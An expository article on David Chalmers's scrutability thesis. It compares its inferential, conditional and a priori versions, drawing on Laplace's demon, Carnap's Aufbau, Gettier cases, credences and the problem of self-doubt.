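# A Priori, Conditional and Cosmoscope Versions of the Scrutability Thesis

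## What a scrutability thesis says and where it came from

A scrutability thesis claims that ideal reasoning could reach every truth about the world from a limited class of basic truths, called the base. A truth that can be reached this way is scrutable from the base. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the name, and in *Constructing the World* (2012) he set out the main versions and defended them at length. The thesis concerns the connection between truths and leaves open whether anyone could learn the base. Perhaps nobody will ever find out what a certain dinosaur ate one morning, but a defender of scrutability holds only that a full enough account of where matter was that morning would settle the question.

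### Laplace's demon

A famous precursor of the scrutability thesis appears in the *Essay on Probabilities* (1814) by the French mathematician Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that grasped all the forces of nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. For such a being, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace used the example to argue that talk of chance reflects human ignorance, and that a being with the full data would have no need of it. Later writers called the being Laplace's demon.

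Chalmers separates Laplace's demon into a base (the laws of physics and the state of the world at one time) and a reasoner of unlimited power. If Laplace was right, a demon in a voter's position could know today which of three candidates will win tomorrow's election.

Laplace's demon probably could not work out every truth, because the base Laplace gave it is too small. Quantum mechanics appears to make the laws indeterministic, so the present state of the world would not settle every future event. Many philosophers hold that a demon with all the physical facts, but no experience of colour, would not know what it is like to see red. The demon could also have a perfect chart of the whole of history and still not know that today is Tuesday, since nothing on the chart marks one of the days as today. Some philosophers think it could miss mathematical and moral truths too.

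Chalmers's remedy is the same each time, which is to give the demon more. Against indeterminism, the base can include the whole distribution of matter through space and time. Against the other gaps, it can include truths about consciousness and about where and when the demon is. (A demon that lives inside the world it studies also runs into paradoxes, and these are one reason why the thesis comes in several versions.)

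Chalmers admits that a demon with this enlarged base does not predict the election in any impressive sense, because the base already includes tomorrow's particles. The demon still has to get from particles to ballots, parties and a winner, none of which is named in the base, and modern scrutability theses are about that step.

### How large the base may grow

If the base can grow whenever someone finds a gap, the thesis risks becoming trivial, because every truth follows from a base that contains every truth. Chalmers therefore requires the base to be compact. It may use only a small number of families of expressions, and it may not use a trick to encode all truths in a few truths.

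The ban on tricks is needed because a small vocabulary is not enough by itself. All the sentences of English can be put in a fixed order, by length and then alphabetically. A single real number, written as an infinite decimal, can then record which of them are true. Its first digit is 1 if the first sentence is true and 0 if it is not, its second digit does the same for the second sentence, and so on. A reasoner who knew the number and the coding scheme could check whether Napoleon died on St Helena by finding that sentence's place in the order and looking up the digit. One truth, stating which number this is, would therefore serve as a base for everything that English can express. Allowing such a base would make the thesis true but worthless, since it would not show how truths about Napoleon depend on truths of any other kind.

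A family is a group of expressions with a common subject, such as the expressions of microphysics, of mathematics or of conscious experience. Chalmers leaves "small" vague, but he considers fewer than ten or so families ideal, twenty acceptable, and more than a hundred "pushing things". The requirement is meant to keep all or most ordinary words for particular places, stuffs and artefacts, such as "London", "water" or "table", out of the base. A compact class also need not contain every truth that its vocabulary can express. A base of physical truths, for example, needs mathematical language but can leave out most mathematical truths.

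He does not define what counts as a trick, either, and proposes to deal with suspicious cases as they come up. This leaves the general thesis imprecise. It matters less for specific proposals, because his own working base, physical and experiential truths with two small additions, is far from a borderline case.

### Carnap's plan to define everything

A base needs a link to all other truths. The most ambitious earlier proposal, made by the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), was that definitions provide this link. Chalmers's *Introduction* (2012) explains that the title of *Constructing the World* is a homage to Carnap's book.

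Carnap wanted to define every expression that science needs from a minimal vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* entry, the basic items of his main system are momentary slices of one person's whole stream of experience. Besides logic, the system has one basic term, for a relation that holds between two slices when the person recollects the earlier as similar in some respect to the later. Carnap used this relation to define sensory qualities, and used those qualities to define the objects of physics. He then defined other people's minds in terms of the behaviour of bodies, and the phenomena of culture in terms of minds and behaviour.

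Chalmers calls the underlying claim Definability: there is a compact class of primitive expressions from which all expressions are definable. If it holds, every truth follows from truths in the primitive vocabulary by logic and definitions alone. From "John is an unmarried man" and the definition of "bachelor" it follows that John is a bachelor. At the limit, one long sentence about similarity would yield all truths. In a toy world with just two experiences, each similar to itself and not to the other, and with R for similarity, the sentence would be:

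∃x ∃y (Rxx & Ryy & ¬Rxy & ¬Ryx & ∀w (w = x ∨ w = y))

Most philosophers think the plan failed, and some of its problems were in the base. Nelson Goodman pointed out that if two sensory qualities always occur together, Carnap's method cannot tell them apart. W. V. Quine objected that Carnap never showed how to translate "quality q is at point x, y, z, t" into the language of experience and logic. Late in the book Carnap tried to do without even R, by saying only that some relation has the right pattern. The mathematician Max Newman saw that this purely logical sentence conveys only how many things there are. In the toy world, the relation of being identical to something already fits the pattern, and it would still fit if the two things were spoons.

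A richer base avoids these objections, and Carnap had no deep reason to refuse one, since he thought a system built on physical particles would suit some purposes better than his own. The other objections concern definition itself, and adding to the base will not answer them.

A good definition must do more than fit the actual facts. If all and only bachelors happened to be untidy men, "untidy man" would pick out the right people but would not define "bachelor". Carnap at first required only this kind of match, and later called that the book's greatest mistake. A common stricter requirement is that a definition be a priori, meaning that someone could know it with justification independent of experience. Justification is empirical when it rests on perception, introspection or testimony. We can know a priori that bachelors are unmarried, even though we may need experience to acquire the concept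 of a bachelor.

By that standard, hardly any ordinary word has a satisfactory definition. For "chair", "run" or "happy", people soon find a case that the word covers and the definition does not, or the reverse. Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is questionable for men in long domestic partnerships. Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, tries to save much of Carnap's programme by adapting his system, whereas Chalmers gives up the definitions.

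### Judging a case without a definition

His main example is knowledge. Philosophers had discussed the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) refuted it in three pages. In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has always owned one and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact the Ford is rented, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but almost everyone agrees that it is not knowledge.

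The obvious repair, requiring that the belief not rest on an inference from a falsehood, does not seem to be enough. Suppose Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at its one real barn. He believes that he sees a barn. His belief is true, justified and not inferred from anything false, but it seems too lucky to be knowledge. Philosophers proposed repairs and counterexamples for decades, and some of the definitions ran to fourteen clauses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no analysis has won wide acceptance.

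Let G describe Smith's situation without using "know" or any near-synonym, and let K be the sentence "Smith knows that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona". Chalmers points out that readers who take in G can tell that K is false without needing a definition of knowledge or any further information about Smith or the world. So the conditional "if G, then not K" looks a priori, although the terms of G do not define "know". Similarly, "there is a red ball" entails "there is a coloured ball", although nobody can define "coloured" in terms of "red".

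A defender of definitions can reply that we must be applying a hidden definition that no one has yet stated. Chalmers accepts that this is possible but denies that it matters. In practice, philosophers test definitions against judgments about cases and drop the definition when the two conflict, so our confidence in those judgments does not depend on having a definition.

Another reply is that a short rule settles this case, namely that a belief based solely on inference from a false belief is not knowledge. Chalmers agrees that there are such rules for when someone lacks knowledge, but there may be none for when someone has it. The only sufficient condition for knowledge may be an enormously detailed description of the case. Timothy Williamson makes a related point, that short stories leave room for deviant versions in which Smith has other evidence that the story omits. Chalmers's description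 rules these out by stipulating that Smith's belief is based solely on the one inference. In general, though, only a very full description is enough, and no actual person could reason from one, which is why Chalmers appeals to an ideal reasoner.

The Gettier case is good evidence that one can apply a word reliably without a definition, but it is much weaker evidence for a scrutability thesis. G contains "believes", "justification", "owns" and "Barcelona", and a compact base would have to exclude most of these words too. Quine also doubted that there is any principled line between the a priori and the empirical. That doubt threatens Chalmers's link as much as Carnap's, and Chalmers needs a separate answer to it.

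### Conditionals and degrees of belief

With definitions gone, the link between the base and any other truth is a conditional: if the base holds, so does that truth. "If" has more than one sense. The material conditional, p ⊃ q, is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. The indicative conditional is the ordinary "if" of "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did". On the proposal that opens *Tenable conditionals*, we assess this sentence by supposing that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy and judging how credible it then is that someone else did.

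Philosophers make this exact with credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A conditional credence, cr(q | p), is one's credence in q on the supposition that p, and it equals cr(p & q) / cr(p) when cr(p) is above zero. On a popular theory, the probability of "if p then q" is the probability of q given p. Zhao discusses this theory in *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals* and notes examples in which intuitive judgments differ from it.

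The credences appropriate to an indicative conditional and to the matching material conditional can differ widely. Roll a fair die, and let p be "the number is even" and q "the number is six". The conditional credence in q given p is 1/3. The material conditional is false only if the die shows two or four, so it deserves a credence of 2/3. The less likely p is, the wider the gap can grow. Before one has looked, a complete description of the world is very unlikely to be true. If D is such a description, with a credence of one in a million, then "D ⊃ the Moon is made of cheese" has a credence of at least 0.999999, because D is probably false. High credence in a material conditional is thus no sign that its first part supports its second, whereas conditional credence does track support. When cr(p) is above zero, if either credence is 1, so is the other. Turner (2014), in *Scrying an Indeterminate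 World*, associates Chalmers's conditional scrutability with the indicative conditional and his a priori scrutability with the material one.

### What depends on it

Chalmers uses scrutability most in the theory of meaning. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Gottlob Frege concluded that names have a sense as well as a reference, but he did not make clear what a sense is. Chalmers proposes that a name's sense is the pattern of what it applies to across all the ways the world might turn out to be that cannot be ruled out a priori. In some of these, the evening star (Hesperus) and the morning star (Phosphorus) are different bodies, so the two names refer to different things.

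Donaldson (2014), in a review of *Constructing the World*, uses an example to show that the proposal needs a neutral way to describe the possibilities. A speaker may have good reason to think that woodchucks and groundhogs are different animals, though they are the same. If told that a field contains three woodchucks, she will count three woodchucks in it, but if told that the same field contains three groundhogs, she will count no woodchucks. If a compact base exists, describing every possibility in its vocabulary avoids the problem.

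For the mind-body problem, the crucial question is what the base must contain. Suppose truths about experience do not follow a priori from physics, but all truths follow a priori from the metaphysically fundamental ones plus small additions, such as truths about the present time. Then physics does not include everything fundamental, and materialism about consciousness is false. A materialist can reject the second assumption, for which Chalmers makes only a tentative case, and still accept weaker scrutability theses.

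A scrutability thesis whose base contains only structural truths bears on scepticism about the external world. If truths about tables follow from truths about structure, then people in a simulation with the right structure have tables too, and most of their beliefs are true.

The thesis also bears on what happens to a word when our beliefs about the world change. *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, a set of lecture slides by Chalmers, uses the example of "water". Before chemistry, nobody could say whether the word referred to H2O or to some other compound, XYZ. Someone with enough information about the look, behaviour, composition and distribution of the stuff around them could say, even if that information didn't include the word "water" or a near-synonym. The claim would be trivial if the information included such a word.

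Chalmers prefers to state the point in terms of truth, because it is unclear what words such as "number" refer to. Given enough information, speakers can tell whether "water is H2O" is true. They can also tell, by reasoning alone, that if the rivers and seas turn out to hold XYZ, then water is XYZ. On this view, when speakers learn a new chemistry, their existing grasp of the word "water", together with the new facts and enough reflection, settles how it applies, so they do not have to decide again what it means.

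## Inferential, conditional and a priori scrutability

Inferential scrutability is about what other truths a reasoner could infer if she learned that a base is true. Conditional scrutability is about what she could judge to be true on the supposition that the base is true. A priori scrutability requires that she not rely on anything she has learned from experience.

In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, Chalmers defines each kind of scrutability as a relation between a sentence, a base and a subject. Let M be the sentence, and let B be a single sentence that joins all the truths in the base with "and".

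- M is inferentially scrutable from B for a subject if the subject, on coming to know B, would be in a position to know M.
- M is conditionally scrutable from B for a subject if the subject is in a position to know that if B holds, M holds.
- M is a priori scrutable from B for a subject if the material conditional B ⊃ M is a priori for that subject.

People are in a position to know something if good enough reasoning from their current position would lead them to know it, whether or not they ever do the reasoning. The definitions mention a subject because "I am hungry" is true for some speakers and false for others, and because people differ in their background knowledge. In the a priori version, only the conditional has to be a priori. Its antecedent can be a physical description of the world, which nobody could know without experience.

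Each relation gives a thesis that there is a compact class of truths from which, for every subject, all truths are scrutable in that way. The a priori thesis matters most to Chalmers, who sometimes calls it simply "the scrutability thesis" in the *Introduction*.

Polger's *Review of David J. Chalmers' Constructing the World* quotes a near-equivalent definition from the book: M is a priori scrutable from a base if M follows logically from sentences in the base together with some a priori truths. If M follows from B and an a priori truth A, then "if B and A, then M" is a priori. Since a reasoner can supply A without experience, "if B, then M" (B ⊃ M) is a priori too. Conversely, if B ⊃ M is a priori, it can serve as the extra a priori truth, because M follows from it and B. Chalmers notes only small complications, such as whether an infinitely long conjunction follows logically from its parts.

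### Water in front of Anna

Chalmers calls his working base PQTI. It consists of physical truths (P), truths about conscious experience (Q, for qualia), a "that's-all" truth that the world contains no more than the rest of the base requires (T), and indexical truths about who one is and what time it is (I). Suppose Anna is standing beside a lake. "There is water in front of me" is then true for her, but PQTI does not contain the word "water".

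If Anna came to know PQTI, she would know that the region in front of her contains an enormous number of H2O molecules. She could work out that the same compound falls as rain and fills the seas, and conclude that there is water in front of her. The sentence is therefore inferentially scrutable for her.

For conditional scrutability, Anna supposes that PQTI is true, without having to learn it, and asks whether, in that case, there is water in front of her. She may use what she already knows, including that water is H2O, which she learned in chemistry at school. She therefore only has to work out from PQTI whether there is H2O in front of her.

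For a priori scrutability, she may not use her school chemistry. She has to work out from PQTI alone which compound makes up the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and rivers around her. Her grasp of the word "water" must then be enough for her to conclude that this liquid is water. If she can do this, "if PQTI, then there is water in front of me" is a priori.

The difference is clearer with a smaller base. If the base is the single sentence "there is liquid H2O in front of me", then "there is water in front of me" is conditionally scrutable from it for Anna. It would not be for a farmer in 1700 who somehow understood the base sentence but had never heard that water is H2O. It is not a priori scrutable for either of them, because chemists needed experiments to discover that water is H2O.

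### Truths that learning the base would destroy

The inferential thesis has counterexamples. Presumably, our world contains no Laplacean demon, but no demon could come to know this, because its existence would make it false. The thesis could instead require the demon to know only the truths about its own world, which does contain a demon. But the demon would then have to know about itself, which leads to three paradoxes listed in the *Introduction*.

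The paradox of complexity is that the demon's mind would have to be as complex as the whole universe, although it is only one part of it. Imagine a universe of 100 switches, ten of which form the demon's memory. The universe has 2^100 possible states and the memory has 2^10, so the memory cannot have a different state for each state that the universe might be in. (If the switches followed a simple pattern, ten might be enough to record it, but they need not follow one.)

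The paradox of prediction is that a demon that can predict its own actions can try to do the opposite. If it predicts that it will raise its left hand, it can raise its right hand instead.

The paradox of knowability concerns truths that the demon never comes to know, perhaps because it never considers them. If q is such a truth, then "q is a truth that the demon never knows" is also true, but the demon can never know it. The logician Frederic Fitch published the general argument in 1963 and credited it to an anonymous referee, whom Joe Salerno later identified as Alonzo Church. Let p be a truth that nobody ever knows, for example that Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died. Then the sentence "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is true. Anyone who knew this sentence would know its first half, p. But that would make its second half false, and nobody can know a falsehood. So nobody can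 know the sentence, even though it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*, philosophers have worked since the early 1980s to understand the result as a paradox. It seems strange that "every truth can be known" should entail "every truth is known".

Chalmers calls a truth Fitchian if properly investigating whether it is true would change whether it is true. "Nobody will think about Caesar's last meal tomorrow" is an everyday example. If it is true, anyone who looked into it tomorrow would make it false. A defender of the inferential thesis can exclude Fitchian truths, but the base causes a similar problem. A complete enough base, B, includes a description of what everyone believes. Presumably nobody ever believes B, so B describes a world in which nobody believes B. If someone came to believe B, it would no longer be true. Nobody can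 therefore know B, and the inferential version concerns what a subject would know in a situation that cannot arise.

Chalmers's remedy is to let the demon suppose the base truths, B. It can then live in a different universe, with as much memory as it needs, and consider what holds in ours if B holds. It therefore does not have to predict its own actions, and it can work out that a world that fits B contains no demon. It can also know that if B holds, then p holds and nobody ever knows that p, since one can know this conditional without knowing p. Fitch's argument would apply again if someone could know the conditional and also learn B, but nobody can learn B.

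A critic might try to rebuild Fitch's argument with "derive" in place of "know". Let p be a truth that nobody derives from the base truths, and consider the sentence "p, and nobody derives p from the base truths". If "the base truths" means those of our world, a reasoner in another world can derive the whole sentence from them without contradiction, because the sentence is about our world, not hers. If the phrase means the base truths of whatever world the reasoner is in, nobody can derive the sentence. Chalmers replies that his theses require only that a truth be derivable from the base truths of the world where it is true, even if the derivation takes place in another world.

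Supposing that the base B is true does not solve the problem raised by the sentence "this sentence is not scrutable from B". If the sentence is true, it is an unscrutable truth, and if it is false, it is a scrutable falsehood. Chalmers treats this as a form of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). A similar sentence raises a problem for any claim that the true sentences are exactly those with a certain property, so he thinks any solution to the liar paradox should also solve this problem.

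### Conditionals that may rest on background knowledge

Heck (2018), in *The Frontloading Argument*, holds that the conditional thesis differs from the a priori thesis in letting the reasoner use empirical background knowledge. For example, Anna's use of her school chemistry is harmless if PQTI lets her work out the chemistry again. It is harder to say what happens when the reasoner needs background knowledge that she may not be able to recover from PQTI.

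Heck recalls an objection of this kind from Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker. They accept that we may be able to know that water is H2O if PQTI holds, but only because we already know that the world is simple. deRosset (2015), in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World*, works out a similar case for temperature. Scientists identify the temperature of a fluid with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Suppose we know a priori that temperature is whatever best plays a certain role, which includes causing our sensations of heat. A non-physical substance, caloric fluid, might come between the motion of the molecules and its usual effects, and play that role better than the motion does. The physical and experiential truths give no information about whether this substance exists, and deRosset argues that Chalmers's that's-all truth, as stated, does not exclude it.

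We can still reject caloric fluid, because it would make the causes of our sensations needlessly complicated. So we can plausibly know that if PQTI holds, temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. It is much less clear that we can know this a priori, because we relied on an assumption about simplicity to reject caloric fluid.

To the worry about simplicity, Chalmers replies that PQTI very plausibly describes a simple world, so the world's simplicity follows from the base. deRosset answers that a description with caloric fluid added would also describe a fairly simple world. To exclude the fluid, we need to know that one particular set of causal links is simple, and the world's overall simplicity does not establish that. This objection seems right. It does not refute the a priori thesis, since the assumption that those links are simple might itself be a priori, but Chalmers would have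 to show that it is.

Polger is not convinced that even a short conditional, the one from Gettier's story to Smith's lack of knowledge, is a priori. He thinks that many different things could be going on when people judge such cases, but admits that he has no account of his own. Without one, his doubt shows only that the example will not persuade everyone, and gives no positive reason to think that the judgment rests on experience.

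### Why the kind of conditional matters

A material conditional can deserve a far higher credence than the conditional credence that goes with it, and the gap matters most when someone later learns that the first part is true. The two credences are related as follows:

cr(B ⊃ M) = 1 − cr(B & ¬M) = 1 − cr(B)(1 − cr(M | B)).

Suppose a person is unsure what an opaque bottle holds. Let B be "the bottle holds a clear liquid without taste or smell" and M be "the bottle holds water". The person has a credence of 0.1 in B, and a credence of 0.9 in M given B. Their credence in the material conditional B ⊃ M is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. They then open the bottle and learn B and nothing more. Under the Principle of Conditionalization, the rule for new evidence in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they should replace each old credence with the old credence given B. Their credence in M becomes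 0.9, and so does their credence in B ⊃ M, because B is now certain.

The fall in credence can be much larger than the one from 0.99 to 0.9. Let N be "the bottle holds gin", with a credence of 0.01 given B. Before anyone opens the bottle, B ⊃ N has a credence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901. Afterwards its credence falls to 0.01. Someone who believed this conditional beforehand could not have used it to learn what was in the bottle, because learning B would have removed their reason for believing it.

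Like any complete description of the world, PQTI is very improbable before investigation, so the material conditional from PQTI to any sentence, true or false, is almost certain. A thesis that required only high credence in such conditionals would be true but worthless.

Chalmers avoids this problem in the conditional version by using conditional credence instead of a material conditional. In *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt*, an excursus in *Constructing the World* (2012), he calls M conditionally scrutable from B if cr*(M | B) is high. The star marks insulated credence, which leaves out a reasoner's doubts about her own reliability. Because the reasoner supposes PQTI, it does not matter how improbable PQTI was beforehand.

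Chalmers does allow the conditional in the a priori version to be material, but he avoids the same problem partly by defining the a priori in terms of knowledge. Suppose that Otto believes PQTI ⊃ M only because he thinks that PQTI is almost certainly false. In fact, PQTI and M are both true. PQTI ⊃ M is equivalent to "either PQTI is false or M is true", so Otto is right only because M happens to be true. He may have justification, but he does not have knowledge, just as Gettier's Smith did not know when he was right only because of where Brown happened to be.

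This answer is not enough by itself, because the glossary also defines a sentence as a priori if there is an a priori warrant, or justification, for believing it. Otto seems to have some justification for believing PQTI ⊃ M, so the warrant has to meet a higher standard to exclude his case.

### Conclusive scrutability

Chalmers calls a scrutability thesis conclusive if it replaces "know" with "know with certainty". M is conclusively conditionally scrutable from B if cr*(M | B) = 1. The glossary also uses a value of 1 for ordinary conditional scrutability, but the excursus reserves it for the conclusive version, which makes the difference clearer. A conclusive a priori warrant supports certainty.

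Requiring certainty nearly solves the problem of improbable bases. By the formula above, B ⊃ M has a credence of 1 only if cr(M | B) = 1 or cr(B) = 0. So a low credence in B cannot by itself make the conditional certain unless that credence is 0.

PQTI may well have a credence of zero, because it specifies exact quantities, and if someone spreads her credence smoothly over a continuous range, each exact value gets zero. PQTI ⊃ M would then have a credence of 1 for every M, so certainty has to mean more than a credence of 1. A dart has zero probability of landing on any particular point of a board, but we cannot rule out a priori that it will land there. For conclusive a priori scrutability, we must be able to rule out by reasoning that B is true and M false. Chalmers describes the Gettier case this way, holding that we can eliminate by reflection the possibility that the story is true and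 Smith has knowledge. For the conditional version, he favours allowing credences conditional on hypotheses with zero credence, so that cr*(M | PQTI) can still be high or low.

Gettier's story also shows how a truth can be scrutable without being conclusively scrutable. A reader will conclude that Smith's belief about Jones or Brown is justified, although in deviant versions of the story other facts undermine the justification. Chalmers accepts that the conclusion is therefore not certain given the story alone, but this is little reason to think it is not scrutable from a full enough description.

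The non-conclusive thesis is stronger than it seems because it covers all truths, including long conjunctions. Suppose 100 truths each have a credence of 0.99 given PQTI and are independent given PQTI. Their conjunction is also a truth, but its credence is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which is not high. If every conjunction of truths must have a high credence given PQTI, only a little doubt can remain about all the truths taken together.

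### Which version implies which

Conclusive a priori scrutability implies conclusive conditional scrutability. If Anna can rule out a priori that B is true and M false, then she should be certain of M when she supposes B, and no background knowledge compatible with B can change this. Without certainty, the implication can fail. Her credence in B ⊃ M may be high only because B is improbable. Even if her credence in M given B is high a priori, her background knowledge may lower it.

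A priori truths are scrutable from any base. If M is a priori, so is B ⊃ M, whatever B is about. For example, "57 + 65 = 122" is a priori scrutable from a base that concerns only the weather. So if all mathematical truths are a priori, none of them needs to be in the base to be scrutable.

A truth that is conditionally scrutable is usually inferentially scrutable too. Someone who knows that M holds if B does, and then learns B, can infer M by elementary logic. She must still know the conditional after learning B, and M must still be true. Fitchian truths fail the second requirement.

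Inferential scrutability does not always imply conditional scrutability, because learning something can provide evidence that supposing it does not. Let B be "it rained in Thebes on a certain day three thousand years ago", and let M be "some evidence of that day's weather has survived". Someone who came to know B could infer M, since she could hardly have found out about the rain otherwise. Someone who merely supposes B has no reason to accept M. Given the Principle of Conditionalization, the two versions agree for someone who learns only B. But anyone who learns B can also notice that she has learned it, and this extra information matters when the truth to be inferred concerns what people know or could find out, though not for most truths about lakes and molecules.

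Conditional scrutability implies a priori scrutability only with a further premise about background knowledge. The reasoner must be able to suppose any empirical evidence she used instead of believing it, and that evidence must either follow a priori from the base or be expressible in a vocabulary small enough to add to the base.

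## The ideal reasoner and the problem of self-doubt

All three versions of the thesis concern what a subject could work out by good enough reasoning. No human could infer from a list of particles that there is a lake, so the thesis needs an ideal reasoner, who makes no mistakes in reasoning and has as much memory and time as she needs.

Perfect reasoning does not give the ideal reasoner extra evidence. If she knows the rules of chess, she can work out whether White can force a win from the opening position, because the answer follows from the rules, but she cannot work out by reasoning alone who won a game in Moscow yesterday. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, similarly distinguishes an ideally rational agent, who responds perfectly to the evidence she has, from a god who knows every fact.

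The idealization also doesn't give the reasoner new concepts. The *Introduction* limits Laplace's claim to propositions that the demon can entertain. The concepts in the base have to be an exception because, as Heck points out, the idealization includes the assumption that we could understand a complete description of a world, and PQTI may use terms from a completed physics that nobody has yet.

Knowing every mathematical truth may require more than unlimited finite reasoning. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if a computer could list the axioms of a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, some truths of arithmetic have no proof from those axioms. Stanley reports in *Constructing Meanings* that Chalmers responds by imagining a reasoner who can think infinitely many thoughts in parallel. She could find out whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes by checking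 them all at once. Logicians call the step from "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on, to "every natural number is F", the omega rule.

Stanley doubts that this idealization is coherent once it goes beyond whole numbers. The real numbers cannot be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, so the reasoner would need a larger infinity of parallel thoughts than the whole numbers require. In set theory, the reasoner would have to check more instances than any set can contain.

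Chalmers thinks the idealization need not rest on a possible being. He admits that there may be no ideal reasoner, only a series of better and better ones. He thinks it matters more whether a warrant exists, and a proof is a warrant even if nobody can carry it out. This helps with very long proofs, but it is less clear that an infinite array of checks counts as a proof. Anyone who cannot accept such arrays can add mathematical principles to the base instead.

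### A drug that ruins arithmetic

Even an ideal reasoner can have grounds for doubting her own reasoning. In *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt*, Chalmers imagines that someone has given John a drug that makes people incompetent at arithmetic, so that any arithmetical belief he forms has at most a 50 per cent chance of being true. Let M be "57 + 65 = 122", and let U be "my judgments about M have at most a 50 per cent chance of being correct". If John finds out about the drug, he learns U, and it seems irrational for him to stay confident of M. His credence in M should be at most 0.5.

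People who have not taken the drug can suppose that they have. On that supposition, they should not trust their arithmetic either, so for them too

cr(M | U) ≤ 0.5.

This applies even to a perfect arithmetician, because she is supposing that her arithmetic is unreliable.

Now suppose that John really has taken the drug. PQTI describes the drug's effects on his brain, and its indexical part tells him which person he is. So PQTI implies U, and cr(U | PQTI) = 1. If nothing else in PQTI restores his confidence in M, then

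cr(M | PQTI) ≤ 0.5.

Conditional scrutability requires this credence to be high. The truth M is therefore not conditionally scrutable from PQTI, and the conditional thesis is false for that base.

One response is to add M to the base. Or John might rely on what PQTI already contains, since it describes many pocket calculators that show 122 when someone adds 57 and 65. But a stronger drug could disrupt all reasoning, including the reasoning that leads from particles to calculators. The argument also works without a drug, since many people are unreliable reasoners, and for each of them PQTI implies "I am an unreliable reasoner". If supposing this should make someone doubt every conclusion she draws, adding a few more truths to the base will not help.

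Chalmers thinks it would be irrational for an ideal reasoner who had proved M to be certain of it whatever she supposed about herself. He compares "it is raining and my judgment that it is raining is unreliable" to G. E. Moore's paradoxical sentence "it is raining and I do not believe it is raining".

Chalmers doubts that anyone could rule out U with certainty, even by introspecting on how well they reason. If the ideal reasoner could, she could still suppose U, and a supposition overrides the evidence against it. For example, someone looking at a clear sky can suppose that it is raining and conclude that, in that case, the streets are wet.

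### Doubting a proof

Christensen had already raised the same difficulty for logic. He imagines that he proves a theorem, T, after having coffee with his friend Jocko, and checks the proof several times, his palms sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99 per cent of people prone to errors in reasoning, and most of them notice nothing except unusually sweaty palms. Christensen holds that he should now be less than certain of T, even if he is among the unaffected 1 per cent and his proof is flawless.

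One might object that the reasoner can dismiss his colleague's warning, because a proof of T also proves that he made no mistake in believing T. Christensen answers that this argument, if it worked, would let anyone with a correct proof ignore even the strongest evidence of having been drugged.

Much weaker doubts have a similar effect. Someone who has made mistakes in balancing a chequebook should not bet a house against a nickel that a complicated proof is correct. Suppose she has a credence of 0.01 that something has impaired her reasoning, a credence of 0.5 in some logical truth if it has, and a credence of 1 if it has not. Her overall credence in the logical truth is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

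Christensen thinks that ideally rational agents would face the same problem, because they could not be certain that they were ideal. A perfect record does not rule out a first mistake, and an impaired agent can feel clear-headed. Suppose an ideal agent is only moderately confident in her skill but is certain of each of 10,000 theorems. She could infer that she had got all 10,000 right, and so must be extremely skilful or extremely lucky. That would be like checking a car's fuel gauge against the fuel level when the gauge is her only evidence of that level.

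This puts three ideals in conflict: beliefs should respect logic, fit the evidence, and reflect what one believes about one's own reliability. Standard probability theory includes only the first. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1 whatever the evidence, so it cannot represent the effect of learning about Jocko's coffee. If we treat truths of arithmetic like truths of logic, then for the same reason the low value of cr(M | U) in John's case is not an ordinary conditional probability.

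### Achilles

Chalmers addresses the problem by separating two kinds of rational principle. Ordinary principles of inference support M. "Level-crossing" principles let beliefs about one's own reliability limit one's other beliefs, and in John's case they override the ordinary ones. Insulated credence, cr*, is the credence that would be rational without the level-crossing principles. Supposing that John has taken the drug then makes no difference to his arithmetic, so cr*(M | U) can be high, or even 1.

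Chalmers imagines a reasoner called Achilles who sometimes enters an insulated state. In that state, Achilles may believe that he is bad at arithmetic but still does arithmetic as if he were not.

Achilles needs some further restrictions. Suppose he believes that he has taken a pill that makes all his mathematical beliefs false. He then works out that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. If he noticed that he believed the theorem, he could infer by ordinary logic that it was false. Chalmers therefore stipulates that Achilles cannot introspect while he is insulated. He cannot perceive anything either, since he might otherwise learn what he believes by observing his own behaviour. (A true base could not mislead him in this way. It could not imply both that all his mathematical beliefs are false and that he believes a true theorem.)

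Achilles might also have predicted, before he became insulated, that he would come to believe the theorem. Chalmers could exclude this prediction by requiring Achilles to ignore all his earlier empirical beliefs, but then conditional scrutability would depend on the notion of the a priori. Chalmers instead argues that if Achilles believes or supposes that he has taken the pill, he has reason to doubt the prediction.

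Chalmers calls insulated reasoning irrational only in a limited way. If Achilles reasons well in every other respect, insulation never keeps him from a true belief that he could have reached by reasoning alone. When he has misleading evidence that he reasons badly, it lets him reach some true beliefs that he would otherwise miss. Insulation does harm only if his reasoning really is bad, because doubt would then have stopped him from trusting it.

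Christensen is stricter about agents who ignore the possibility of their own errors. He compares them to someone who is certain that it is four o'clock because her watch shows it, and has never considered that the watch might be wrong. He denies that such agents are ideally rational, but thinks they are useful for studying how logic constrains belief. Similarly, a betting theorist may imagine an agent who cares only about money without recommending that anyone live like that.

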